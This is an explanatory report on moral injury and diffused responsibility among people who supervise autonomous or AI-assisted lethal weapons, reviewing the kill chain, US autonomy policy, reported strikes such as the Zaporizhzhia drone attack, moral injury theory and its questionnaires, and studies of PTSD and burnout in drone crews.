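# Moral injury and diffused responsibility when humans supervise autonomous lethal systems

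## How a supervised strike works and who does what

Armed forces increasingly let software find, rank, follow and sometimes attack targets while a person supervises. Does handing parts of the killing to a machine protect that person from moral injury or make it worse, and does it change how well they supervise? Moral injury means lasting guilt, shame, anger or loss of trust after doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or being drawn into acts that violate one's own moral beliefs.

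Writers disagree about whether autonomous weapons would reduce moral injury. In *Army of None*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre wrote that fewer soldiers would "presumably" suffer it if autonomous weapons bore the burden of killing. Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, quotes that passage in *Conscientious Centaurs* and doubts it, arguing that people who work in a team with a lethal machine may come to feel responsible for what it does, especially if it breaks the laws of war. Neither prediction rests on measurement, and Alexander calls the argument a theoretical exploration. Clinicians have yet to publish a study of moral injury in supervisors of autonomous weapons, so conclusions about them rely heavily on inference from drone crews and laboratory experiments.

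### The six steps of an attack

US military doctrine divides an attack on a newly spotted target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The fourth step, more plainly called "select", is when somebody decides to attack this particular target. Delegation means handing any of these steps to software.

People do nearly all the work in a strike by the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone that a crew flies remotely, often from another continent. The pilot and the sensor operator sit side by side in a ground station. The pilot flies the aircraft and fires its weapons, and the sensor operator runs the cameras and the targeting laser. An intelligence coordinator connects them to analysts at other sites, who watch the same video. A commander, usually at another site, has the authority to approve a strike, and a military lawyer advises the commander.

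Smaller drones need fewer people, but a single small attack drone in Ukraine still takes three to six, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The team has a pilot for each drone in the group, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

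Finding means noticing something that might be a target. For a Reaper, this is largely the analysts' job. They work from intercepted calls, informants' reports and long stretches of video, and they tell the sensor operator where to search with the camera. Software has taken over more of this step than of any other, because there is far more video and signals data than analysts can look at. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, takes in feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, along with reports civilians send through a chatbot, and runs AI analysis on live video.

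Fixing a target means establishing where and what it is. The sensor operator zooms in and reads off a position while the analysts argue over whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel. The target is then tracked, or kept in view, until somebody makes a decision, which can take minutes or days, with crews changing shift in between. Software can do much of the fixing and tracking by recognising a type of object and keeping a camera locked on it, and CSIS describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine.

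The commander and the lawyer become involved at selection. The lawyer advises on whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. The commander approves or refuses. The pilot and sensor operator can also influence the decision, for example by reporting that a child has walked into view, and they must refuse a plainly unlawful order. Software can already propose and rank targets at this step and match a weapon to each. Most of the political argument is about whether it should also make the choice.

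In the engage step, the Reaper's pilot releases the weapon. If it is a laser-guided missile, the sensor operator holds the laser on the aim point until impact, and can sometimes steer the missile away at the last moment. Two people therefore take a direct part in the killing, and one of them has to watch the target throughout. On small drones in Ukraine, software often does the guiding. A pilot picks the target, and machine vision then steers the drone over what soldiers call the last mile, where jamming is most likely to cut the radio link.

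The assess step comes after the explosion. The Reaper stays overhead while the crew and analysts examine the wreckage and the bodies to judge what the strike did. Software can compare images from before and after. But a drone that destroys itself in the attack cannot film the aftermath, so the people who launched it may see nothing unless another aircraft is filming.

### In, on and out of the loop

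People usually describe the human role by its place relative to a "loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force officer John Boyd set out as a model of combat. Alexander gives the common definitions. A person *in* the loop decides what the system does at each stage, or at least selects the targets it will engage. When the person is *on* the loop, the system operates mostly by itself, but the person can step in at any time. When the person is *out of* the loop, the system goes through the whole cycle alone.

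Missile defence is the standard example of a human on the loop. A ship attacked by many missiles may have only seconds to respond, so the crew lets the defensive system fire on its own but can stop it. "Operator" covers anyone who controls or supervises a weapon, but "supervisor" is the better word when the machine performs most of the task and the person only approves its actions or can intervene.

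These labels describe where a person sits in the process, but not how much the person knows or how long they have to think. A commander who has watched a house for two days through a Reaper's camera is in the loop. An officer who clicks "approve" on a target that software put on the screen a moment earlier is also in the loop, although the two jobs are very different psychologically.

US policy uses different terms. Its governing document, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition depends on the fourth and fifth steps of the attack, so a weapon can meet it even if people did all the finding and fixing. It also expressly includes weapons whose operator can override them, so it covers systems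 with a person on the loop as well as those with a person out of it. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets a person has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the first version of the directive, from 2012, used "human operator" where the current one uses "operator". The change made little difference because the new text defines an operator as a person.

Officials sometimes describe the policy more strongly than its wording supports. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's policy section calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that needs no further intervention once it is running has nobody in the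 loop in the ordinary sense, so the official's statement is true of such a weapon only if switching it on counts as being in the loop.

Other governments are not bound by the American definition, and the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reports that international forums have not agreed on one. The American definition may also change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. CSIS wants the update to cover software as well as munitions. It argues that a program that picks targets and sends drones to hit them is selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense, even if each drone is simple. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. The choice affects who counts as supervising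 an autonomous weapon. Under CSIS's proposal, an officer who watches targeting software at headquarters and never sees a drone could count as a supervisor.

### Three kinds of strike

Remotely piloted strikes are at the least automated end of the range. Software steadies the picture and helps fly the aircraft, but people make every judgement about the target, and several of them see it before and after the weapon hits. Nearly all clinical research on drone operators concerns this kind of work.

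Strikes on targets that software has proposed fall in the middle. The software, usually called a targeting decision-support system, detects, ranks or suggests targets, and a person decides on the attack. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, gives the example of Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza and which reportedly produced a database of some 37,000 potential human targets. The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which by Moffett's account has helped to generate more than 1,000 targets a day. The aircraft and missile may be the same as in a strike without such software, but the person enters the process later. Someone who receives a name or a set of coordinates already labelled "target" has not taken part in finding and fixing the target, and so has less to check the label against.

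On February 28, 2026, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 156 people, most of them children. According to Moffett, a US inquiry found that the school was still on file as part of a neighbouring military compound, though the two had been separate for years. Officials blamed old data, not the technology. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI picked the wrong building, but better evidence that the decision to strike depends heavily on existing records, whether a person or a machine reads them.

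In the least supervised strikes, a drone finishes its attack with no link to an operator. The clearest reported case happened on July 6, 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a gas station. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, reconstructs the attack. People programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, and it navigated by comparing the ground below with terrain images in its memory. Near the station, its software was supposed to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise, but the drone hit a wall first and exploded. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running for cover, and two men.

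Physical evidence suggests that the drone was autonomous. It carried a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna. Ukrainian officials told the Times that they could read the computer's terrain images and target-recognition code because its contents were unencrypted. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the independent Russian news outlet's summary of the investigation.

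Most of this comes from one side in the war. The Times examined debris from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the part inside was its Jetson Orin minicomputer, but Meduza points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) repeated the Times's account without confirming it separately. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts examined captured drones of a different Russian model, the V2U, and found that they also lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. It seems well supported that Russia is flying attack drones with no operator link, but the details of this flight are less certain.

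How autonomous the drone was depends on what counts as its target. If the target was the tank, the drone was built to select its own target, and it meets the American definition. If the target was the gas station, people had selected it before launch, and the software only chose where to hit. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer interviewed, called it "a preprogrammed tool". As far as anyone has reported, the software was searching for tanks and did not select the people nearby as targets. That may help explain why the United Nations and the Red Cross, a day after the Times published, still described the autonomous targeting of humans as something that had not yet happened. AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports their warning that the world is "dangerously close" to it.

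### Four senses of responsibility

The question of who was responsible for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia can have at least four meanings, and the research on operators does not always distinguish them.

Everyone whose actions helped bring about the outcome is causally responsible for it. Here that includes whoever trained the software on propane tanks, whoever entered the route and whoever launched the drone. Moral responsibility is narrower because it concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew, what they could have foreseen and whether they had a real choice. A technician who fitted the battery is causally responsible but may deserve very little blame.

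Legal responsibility concerns whom a court or a military authority can hold to account. Moffett thinks that treating every fuel container as a target is probably a war crime, which would direct more attention to the people who set that rule than to the launch crew. The American official who spoke to NOTUS was also referring to legal responsibility when saying that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command".

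Felt responsibility is how responsible a person feels, and it can differ from all the other kinds. Alexander uses the example of a Marine company commander whose subordinate commits a war crime. The commander did not fire the shot and could not have controlled it, but may feel responsible for years and in some cases may also face legal consequences. A person can also be plainly to blame and not feel responsible, perhaps because the decision seemed to be somebody else's.

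Moral injury depends most directly on whether supervisors feel responsible, while laws and military directives deal with legal responsibility. A rule that names the supervisor as the accountable person does not determine what the supervisor will feel, or whether that feeling will make the supervisor more careful. The people who sent the drone to the gas station had no video link to it and may not have known that evening that it had killed anyone.

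## How moral injury arises and how it is measured

Clinicians who worked with American veterans produced two accounts of moral injury, which differ over who does the wrong. In one, a leader betrays the injured person. In the other, the injured person commits, fails to prevent or witnesses a wrongful act.

### Betrayal and transgression

Jonathan Shay, who spent 20 years as the psychiatrist at a small Boston clinic for deeply troubled Vietnam veterans, introduced the term "moral injury" to mental health care. His 1994 book *Achilles in Vietnam* compares these patients with the hero of Homer's *Iliad*, whose commander, Agamemnon, humiliates him in front of the army by seizing his prize of honour. In *Moral Injury*, Shay (2014) writes that the injury occurs when a leader with a rightful claim to obedience betrays "what's right" and a great deal is at stake. It mainly damages trust. Veterans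 who have lost trust expect other people to harm and humiliate them, so they strike first, withdraw or deceive.

In *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009) focus on the veteran's own conduct. They define moral injury as the lasting effect of committing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that "transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations", whether or not a leader did anything wrong.

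Shay illustrates this with a story from Fallujah, Iraq. An enemy sniper had shot several Marines. A Marine sniper found him in his scope and saw that the man had a baby strapped to his chest. The Marine understood the laws of war and his rules of engagement to permit the shot, and thought he owed it to the men he was protecting. He fired and watched the bullet land. Nobody had betrayed him, but Shay expects the Marine to live with the memory for the rest of his life.

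The two kinds of injury can also occur together. Shay gives the example of a Marine who obeys an order to leave a wounded friend behind and may afterwards blame both the officer and himself. Soldiers often blame themselves and others at the same time, according to *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury* (2025).

### From the event to lasting shame

Litz and colleagues also proposed a causal model, which most later research has adopted. It begins with a potentially morally injurious event, one that could cause moral injury whether or not it does. The sniper's shot is an example. Nobody has reported how he fared afterwards, so his thoughts below are invented.

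The event then conflicts with what the person believes about right and wrong. Litz and colleagues think most service members come to terms with most of what they do in war because their training, their role, the rules of engagement and the people around them help them make sense of it. The conflict may surface only later, at home, when those supports are gone.

Next the person tries to explain why it happened. Psychologists call this explanation an attribution. The sniper might tell himself that he had a few seconds and that his friends were being shot. Or he might conclude that he is the kind of man who kills babies. In the model, the second explanation is much more dangerous because it is internal (the cause lies in him rather than the situation), global (it covers his whole character) and stable (he can't expect it to change).

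How a veteran explains the event to himself affects whether he feels guilt or shame. Guilt is about an act and tends to make people want to confess or make amends, while shame is about the self and makes people hide. A veteran who hides avoids people who might challenge his harsh explanation, such as a friend who knows what happened and thinks no less of him. Without them, he is less likely to forgive himself. He condemns himself instead, the memories keep intruding, he avoids whatever brings them back, and he may start to sabotage his own life. Each intrusion revives the original conflict, so the process can sustain itself for years.

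In 2009 there was almost no research on moral injury itself, so Litz and colleagues relied on older studies of killing, atrocities and guilt. In one, Vietnam veterans who had killed but seen only light combat had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than veterans who had seen heavy combat without killing. In another, guilt about combat explained 30 per cent of the unique variation in intrusive memories and avoidance, and once the researchers controlled for guilt, the amount of combat no longer predicted symptoms. In a third, of 1,248 male Vietnam veterans, guilt accounted for part of the link between atrocities and both PTSD and depression.

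These results fit the model, but they don't establish the order of its steps. The veterans were mostly looking back over many years, and someone who is depressed now may well remember more guilt. In *Moral injury*, a review of the field, Litz (2025) calls the science "preparadigmatic", meaning that it still lacks an agreed theory to test. Litz counted 2,569 publications with "moral injury" in the title since 2009. Only 331 were peer-reviewed empirical studies, and 98 of those measured exposure to morally injurious events, moral injury or a stand-in for it as an outcome.

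### Where felt responsibility comes in

Felt responsibility matters most when the person explains the event. Someone who feels that a death was partly their doing has to account for their own part in it, may do so harshly, and has much more to feel guilty about than someone who feels they had no part.

According to *Cognitive therapy for moral injury in post-traumatic stress disorder*, patients who have done harm often overestimate their personal responsibility, which leads to guilt and shame. They tend to give too little weight to the circumstances, their own exhaustion and what other people did.

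Litz and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which killing, or failing to prevent killing, was more strongly linked to PTSD, other psychiatric symptoms and suicide than more passive roles were. *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel* (Easterbrook, Plouffe and colleagues, 2022) analysed a survey of 2,941 serving and former members. About 7 per cent of those who had deployed had felt responsible for the death of a Canadian or allied service member. Of the eight stressful deployment experiences in the survey, the two strongest predictors of moral injury scores were feeling responsible for such a death and facing a threat without being able to respond.

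The Canadian finding, however, concerns the deaths of comrades, not of people the respondents had attacked. It is also only a correlation, and it relies on a questionnaire that partly counts bad events rather than the harm they caused.

Anger and distrust depend less on felt responsibility than guilt and shame do. A soldier can feel blameless for a massacre and still be sickened by having watched it, or furious with the officers who ordered it. If working with software makes supervisors feel less responsible, the model predicts less guilt and shame, but it gives no reason to expect less anger at whoever deployed the software. This is an inference, since the studies behind the model involved no such software.

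### PTSD, burnout and remorse

Moral injury can arise without the exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence that a diagnosis of PTSD requires. *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury* (Litz, Plouffe and colleagues, 2022) lists drone strikes among the events that can cause moral injury without any threat to the person's own life.

The symptoms of moral injury and PTSD overlap a good deal. People with either condition may relive the event, avoid reminders of it, lose interest in things they used to enjoy and feel cut off from others. The constant alertness typical of PTSD seems to come from fear, and the studies Litz and colleagues reviewed in 2009 did not find it linked to atrocities. Shay disagrees in cases where leaders are to blame, because he has seen patients whose bodies reacted to betrayal as if to a physical attack. He also thinks moral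 injury does more damage than PTSD. An analogy reported in On Being's *Beyond PTSD to "Moral Injury"* compares PTSD to a shrapnel wound and moral injury to the infection or bleeding that kills the soldier.

Clinicians also treat self-blame differently in the two conditions. They usually assume that PTSD patients who blame themselves are mistaken and that a therapist can help them see it. Litz points out that a morally injured person's self-blame may be accurate.

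Three years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, 8.6 per cent of the Ukrainians in one study had probable PTSD, and the severity of their PTSD symptoms correlated with moral injury at r = .47 to .58, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026). Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share roughly 22 to 34 per cent of their variation. The link is substantial, but most of the variation in each measure is unexplained by the other.

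Similar wording probably does not explain the link, because the designers of that study's moral injury questionnaire deliberately left out symptoms typical of PTSD. But a correlation of this size cannot prove that the conditions are separate, and people who lived through more of the war may have more of both. The Ukrainians reported more loss of trust than shame, as one might expect of people whose country had been invaded. Drone crews may well show a different balance.

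Burnout is exhaustion, cynicism about one's job and a feeling of being ineffective, caused by prolonged strain at work. Night shifts and short staffing can cause it even when no one has done anything wrong. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026), a study of drone crews, accordingly lists burnout and moral injury as separate outcomes. An operator can have both, but leave is more likely to help with exhaustion than with moral injury.

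The boundary between moral injury and ordinary remorse is less clear. Litz and Walker (2025), in *Moral Injury*, describe a continuum. Moral frustration is at the mild end, such as irritation at the world's failure to deal with global warming. Moral distress is more intense and follows something specific; their example is cheating on a loving partner. They reserve "moral injury" for reactions severe enough to disrupt a person's work, relationships or ability to function. The emotions are much the same all along the continuum. A pilot who deeply regrets a strike every day but still works, sleeps and enjoys his children's company does not have a moral injury in this sense.

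### Two questionnaires

Much of what researchers report about moral injury depends on the Moral Injury Events Scale. Bill Nash, a specialist in combat stress, wrote its items for a study of deployed US Marines, and he and his colleagues published it in 2013. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The statements cover three facets:

- **Witnessing:** seeing other people's immoral acts, and being troubled by it.
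- **Self:** acting against one's own morals and being troubled by it, and failing to act and being troubled by that.
- **Betrayal:** by leaders, by fellow service members and by people outside the military.

Researchers have not settled on this three-part grouping. Nash and colleagues found two factors, transgression and betrayal. A later team found three, as did Colon Rivera and colleagues: the person's own transgressions, other people's transgressions, and betrayal. Another analysis kept only the two kinds of transgression.

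A more serious problem is that six of the nine statements are about what happened and only three are about how the person feels about it, yet many researchers add up all nine scores and call the total moral injury. Suppose one soldier saw a colleague beat a prisoner and feels that leaders, comrades and civilians all let him down, but has come to terms with it. He gives 6 to the witnessing statement and to each of the three betrayal statements, and 1 to the other five, for a total of 29. Another soldier shot a civilian at a checkpoint and can no longer hold down a job. She gives 6 to having violated her own morals and 6 to being troubled by it, and 1 to the other seven, for a total of 19. The first soldier's moral injury therefore appears much worse, although the second soldier is the one who needs help.

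Combining exposure to events and distress about them in one score also inflates correlations with measures such as depression, because both partly measure distress. If a drone unit's average score falls after it introduces targeting software, its crews may have encountered fewer events that they thought wrong, or they may have encountered just as many and been less troubled by them. Researchers cannot tell which from the total score, though the difference matters to anyone worried about the quality of supervision.

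The scale is still useful as a rough record of what people say happened to them, though the resulting figures are not rates of moral injury. In two nationally representative studies of US veterans, between 10.8 and 18.8 per cent reported transgressions of their own, and between 25.5 and 41.1 per cent reported betrayal. The ranges are wide largely because the two teams used different thresholds for counting an answer as a yes.

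The Moral Injury Outcome Scale, which Litz, Plouffe and colleagues published in 2022, distinguishes the event from the reaction to it. Its designers interviewed 72 serving and former military personnel and 76 clinicians and chaplains in the United States, Britain, Israel, Australia and Canada, and asked how such events had changed people's lives. They removed anything typical of PTSD or depression, wrote about 300 candidate items, and cut them to 14.

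Respondents first indicate whether their worst experience was something they did or failed to do, something they saw, or something another person did to them. They then rate 14 statements for the past month. Seven concern shame, such as "I blame myself" and "I am not the good person I thought I was", and seven concern broken trust, such as "I have lost faith in humanity". Each statement is scored from 0 to 4, for a maximum total of 56. Further questions cover how much the symptoms interfere with daily life.

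This is a clear improvement, and the division into shame and broken trust fits the accounts of Litz and Shay well. But the scale has weaknesses. Litz writes that independent raters agreed unanimously on which items fitted which theme, whereas the 2022 paper reports that the team kept 27 items on which at least half of the 19 raters agreed, then added seven more that it considered important. The designers also had not tested whether scores on the scale predict anything that PTSD and depression scores don't.

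Its answers also depend on memory, as those on the Events Scale do. Litz cites two studies from the 1990s in which people reported their traumatic experiences twice. Their reports of what had happened changed as their PTSD symptoms did, so a person whose symptoms have worsened may report a worse event than before.

### Diagnosis and the case against it

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) does not list moral injury as a mental disorder. In September 2025 the association renamed the category "Religious or Spiritual Problem" as "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The category belongs to a part of the manual for difficulties that may bring someone to a clinician but are not disorders. A clinician can now record a moral problem, but the manual still has no criteria for diagnosing moral injury. Harvard's Human Flourishing Program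 (2025), which had worked on the proposal, therefore somewhat overstated the change when it announced it under the headline "DSM recognizes moral injury".

VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025), in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, suggest the name "moral injury disorder" for distress that is especially severe and persistent and goes beyond cultural and religious norms. Litz and Walker argue that this is unnecessary, since doctors treat irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue without classing them as formal diseases, and that a strict cut-off for moral injury would be arbitrary.

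A strong objection to treating moral injury as a medical problem at all is that the guilt is sometimes warranted. A person who killed civilians through carelessness, for example, ought to feel guilty. If clinicians call that guilt an injury, they turn a correct moral judgement into a symptom and may draw attention away from the dead and from whoever gave the order.

In *Moral injury research at a crossroads*, Acampora, Munch-Jurisic and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that since 2009 researchers have looked for the damage in the individual's beliefs and lost sight of the relationships and institutions that Shay wrote about. One of their examples is Tyler Boudreau, a Marine who served in Iraq in 2004. He says his moral injury came from the whole experience of occupying a country and dealing with its civilians, not from a single event. A questionnaire that starts by asking for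 the worst event would miss much of that experience.

Litz and colleagues anticipated part of the objection in 2009, when they wrote that they did not want to "medicalize or pathologize" moral distress. In later work, Litz accepts that some patients really did terrible things and that a therapist should not try to persuade them otherwise. Purcell, Griffin and colleagues (2018) take a similar view of forgiveness in *Opening a Door to a New Life*, and quote a priest who thought any cure must include honestly acknowledging "yes, I did this".

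The reply justifies offering help, since someone can deserve their guilt and still need treatment if they are drinking heavily or thinking of suicide. It is less convincing on how much guilt a therapist should leave in place, because that depends on how responsible the patient really was. Responsibility is hard to judge even for the sniper, who aimed and fired by himself, and it would be harder to judge for a supervisor who spent a few seconds approving a target that software had proposed.

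The objection also affects how to read a low score. The Outcome Scale begins by asking about an experience that went against the respondent's own moral code, and people who report none skip the rest. An officer who approved an unlawful strike and saw nothing wrong with it would therefore record no moral injury.

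## What studies of drone crews have found

Researchers have studied drone crews for about twenty years but have mostly asked about PTSD, general distress and exhaustion. Few have tried to measure moral injury. A squadron could have very little PTSD and still include many people who feel guilty or ashamed about a strike.

### How many crew members have symptoms

The best-known finding is that 4.3 per cent of drone operators surveyed had the symptom pattern of PTSD. It comes from *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), which surveyed 1,084 operators of Predator and Reaper drones. Respondents rated how much each of 17 PTSD symptoms had bothered them in the past month, from "not at all" to "extremely". The 47 people counted as having the pattern reported at least one symptom of reliving an event, three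 of avoidance or numbness and two of heightened arousal, all at a moderate level or worse. Only 17 of them, or 1.6 per cent of the sample, also reached the higher total score that specialists recommend for estimating how common PTSD is in a population.

Both figures are well below the 10 to 18 per cent that the same authors give for troops returning from deployment. Poor sleep was much more common. About a third of the operators without the PTSD pattern had at least moderate trouble falling or staying asleep.

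In *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014) found high general distress in 10.7 per cent of operators. They almost certainly used the same survey as the other paper, since the response rate is identical and the number and make-up of the respondents nearly match, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

An earlier survey of 670 operators, in 2010, had found worse results, with about 20 per cent highly distressed and 5 per cent having high PTSD scores. Between the surveys, the Air Force placed psychologists with security clearances inside drone units, which may have helped. But the researchers also switched from paper forms, handed out in person, to a web survey, and the crews were newer to the job. In 2010, 64 per cent of respondents had been in their post for more than two years, against 42 per cent in the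 later survey. Because long-serving operators were more likely to have symptoms, some of the improvement may reflect turnover. The share of operators working more than 50 hours a week rose slightly, from 35 to 39 per cent, so shorter hours do not explain the improvement.

Exhaustion is more common than PTSD, and it does not seem to depend on firing weapons. The Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report* (2013) cites a voluntary survey in which 19.5 per cent of 600 Predator and Reaper crew members had high emotional exhaustion. Among 264 crew members of the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone, the figure was 33 per cent.

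*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), a later Air Force study, reported a PTSD rate of 6.15 per cent. The higher rate doesn't mean that crews' mental health had worsened, because the two studies differed in whom they included and how they measured symptoms. All 715 people in the later study had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time, whereas the earlier survey was open to everyone in the job. The later study also used a newer version of the questionnaire.

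Israeli operators reported few symptoms. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, gave questionnaires on depression, anxiety and PTSD to 41 Israeli Air Force operators and found no clinical PTSD. Operators with more than three years in the job averaged 5.69 on the depression scale, against 2.58 for newer ones, though both averages are within the normal range on a scale that runs to 63. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, since between 28 and 34 people completed each trauma questionnaire, and some of the 41 were still in training. The researchers also compared so many subgroups that a few differences would probably have looked significant by chance. They suspected that some operators feared being identified from their answers because the community is so small.

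*Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) used medical records to follow 678,548 enlisted soldiers who served between 2012 and 2014, including 2,856 who had worked as drone operators. Clinicians had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26 per cent of the operators and 6.87 per cent of the other soldiers. The operators were younger, had higher aptitude scores and were somewhat less likely to have deployed to combat. After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, the operators' hazard of a new diagnosis, roughly their chance of receiving one at any given moment, was still 34 per cent lower.

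A much higher figure for the same operators is also in circulation. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a 2026 review by the Chinese military doctors Xue, Sun and colleagues, credits Nelson's team with finding PTSD in 8.2 per cent of Army drone operators within 24 months. Nelson's paper contains no such result, and 3.26 per cent is the better figure for the Army. The 8.2 per cent probably came from the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center, whose researchers found that this share of 709 Air Force drone pilots had received a mental health diagnosis or counselling, including counselling for marital problems, between 2003 and 2011. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, a 2023 review by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, then gave 8.2 per cent as the share of operators who receive a mental health diagnosis in their first two years. By 2026 the figure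 was being reported as a PTSD rate for the Army.

### Why reviews disagree

Reviewers disagree about whether drone crews fare worse than other troops, and one review includes evidence for both answers. Norrholm and colleagues write that drone crews have more psychiatric symptoms in general than crews of ordinary military aircraft, but they later cite recent work in which drone pilots appear less likely than those crews to develop PTSD. Studies support both statements, and much of the conflict comes from how researchers measured illness and whom they compared with drone crews.

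Questionnaires can indicate far more PTSD than clinicians would diagnose. Suppose 10 people in a hypothetical group of 1,000 crew members have PTSD. If a questionnaire correctly flags nine of them and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other 990, it flags about 39 people, so a survey result of about 4 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent. Air Force medical records showed PTSD diagnoses in less than 1 per cent of drone pilots. According to Gal and colleagues, *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, by Wood, Chappelle and colleagues, added clinical interviews to the questionnaires and identified nobody with current PTSD from remote warfare. It did find distress, depression and anxiety, but the more distressed operators did not regard remote warfare as a significant cause.

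Medical records have the opposite fault because they omit anyone who avoids the doctor, and pilots have a strong reason to do so. Under the Air Force policy that the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center described in 2013, a pilot with a mental health diagnosis had to stop flying at once. The pilot could apply for a waiver only after a set period without symptoms or medication, typically six months to a year. In the meantime, the pilot lost flight pay and became less competitive for promotion. These penalties applied to a diagnosis of depression but not to counselling.

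Anonymous surveys reduce this problem but do not remove it. Only about half of the operators answered the large Air Force survey. Their commanders sent the invitation, and the Air Force designed the survey so that operators could complete it at their workstations during duty hours. Operators with symptoms may have been less likely to answer because they distrusted the promise of anonymity, or more likely to answer because they wanted help, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

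The Army result has a similar weakness. After adjustment, drone operators were 35 per cent less likely than other soldiers to take the PTSD questionnaire, and the 178 who took it scored about the same as other soldiers. Operators' low rate of diagnosis could mean that they are healthier, but it could also mean, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, that they play down their symptoms so that they can keep working.

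Another source of disagreement is the definition of PTSD. Xue and colleagues write that drone operators often fail to meet the requirement of exposure to a traumatic event, because their own lives were not in danger. But Norrholm and colleagues point out that under the current diagnostic manual, published in 2013, exposure through a screen counts if it is part of a person's work. Watching people die on a Reaper's video feed can therefore qualify, though many operators seem not to know this.

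The choice of comparison group matters at least as much as any of this. Drone crews look better or worse depending on which of these groups they stand beside:

| Comparison group | How drone crews compared | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force pilots who deployed with crewed aircraft | No significant difference in mental health diagnoses and counselling, after adjustment | Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center |
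| Other enlisted soldiers in the US Army | 34 per cent lower hazard of a PTSD diagnosis, after adjustment | Nelson and colleagues |
| Soldiers returning from Iraq or Afghanistan | Fewer with high PTSD scores: 5 per cent in 2010, against 12 to 17 per cent | Chappelle and colleagues |
| Airmen in non-combat jobs at the same bases | More with high PTSD scores: 5 per cent in 2010, against 2 per cent | Chappelle and colleagues |

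The comparison with pilots of crewed aircraft is limited because most of the 709 drone pilots had flown crewed aircraft on earlier deployments. Only 82 had never deployed, so the researchers were mostly comparing current pilots of crewed aircraft with former ones. They also left out everyone in the drone crew except the pilot. Military researchers later examined Air Force medical records for 2003 to 2019 and separated pilots from the rest of the crew. Drone pilots had mental and behavioural health problems at less than half the rate of airmen in other jobs. The rest of the crew had about the same overall rate as other airmen, but 32 per cent more new diagnoses of PTSD. Studies that cover only pilots may therefore miss the people who most need help.

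### Overwork as a rival explanation

When Chappelle and colleagues asked operators what caused them most stress at work, the main answers were too few staff, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours. Combat was not among the main answers. This suggests that much of the distress in drone units has little to do with killing, as does the high exhaustion of Global Hawk crews. The answers are weaker evidence that killing does no harm, because an operator may find it much easier to complain to the Air Force about scheduling than about a child's death.

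The statistical evidence on hours is mixed. In the final analysis of the survey that produced the 4.3 per cent figure, operators who worked 51 hours or more a week were 2.36 times as likely to have the PTSD pattern as those who worked fewer hours. When Chappelle and colleagues included all the other personal and work variables, the figure fell to 1.65, with a margin of error wide enough to include no effect. They also did not ask what the operators had seen or done, so the survey could not show whether those who worked long hours had also watched more deaths.

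In the 2019 study, operators had greater odds of meeting the criteria for PTSD if they worked more than 50 hours a week, had witnessed more bystander deaths at enemy hands, or felt partly responsible for more harm to bystanders. An overworked operator who has also seen a strike go wrong may be at particular risk, although the published summary does not report whether the two risks multiply.

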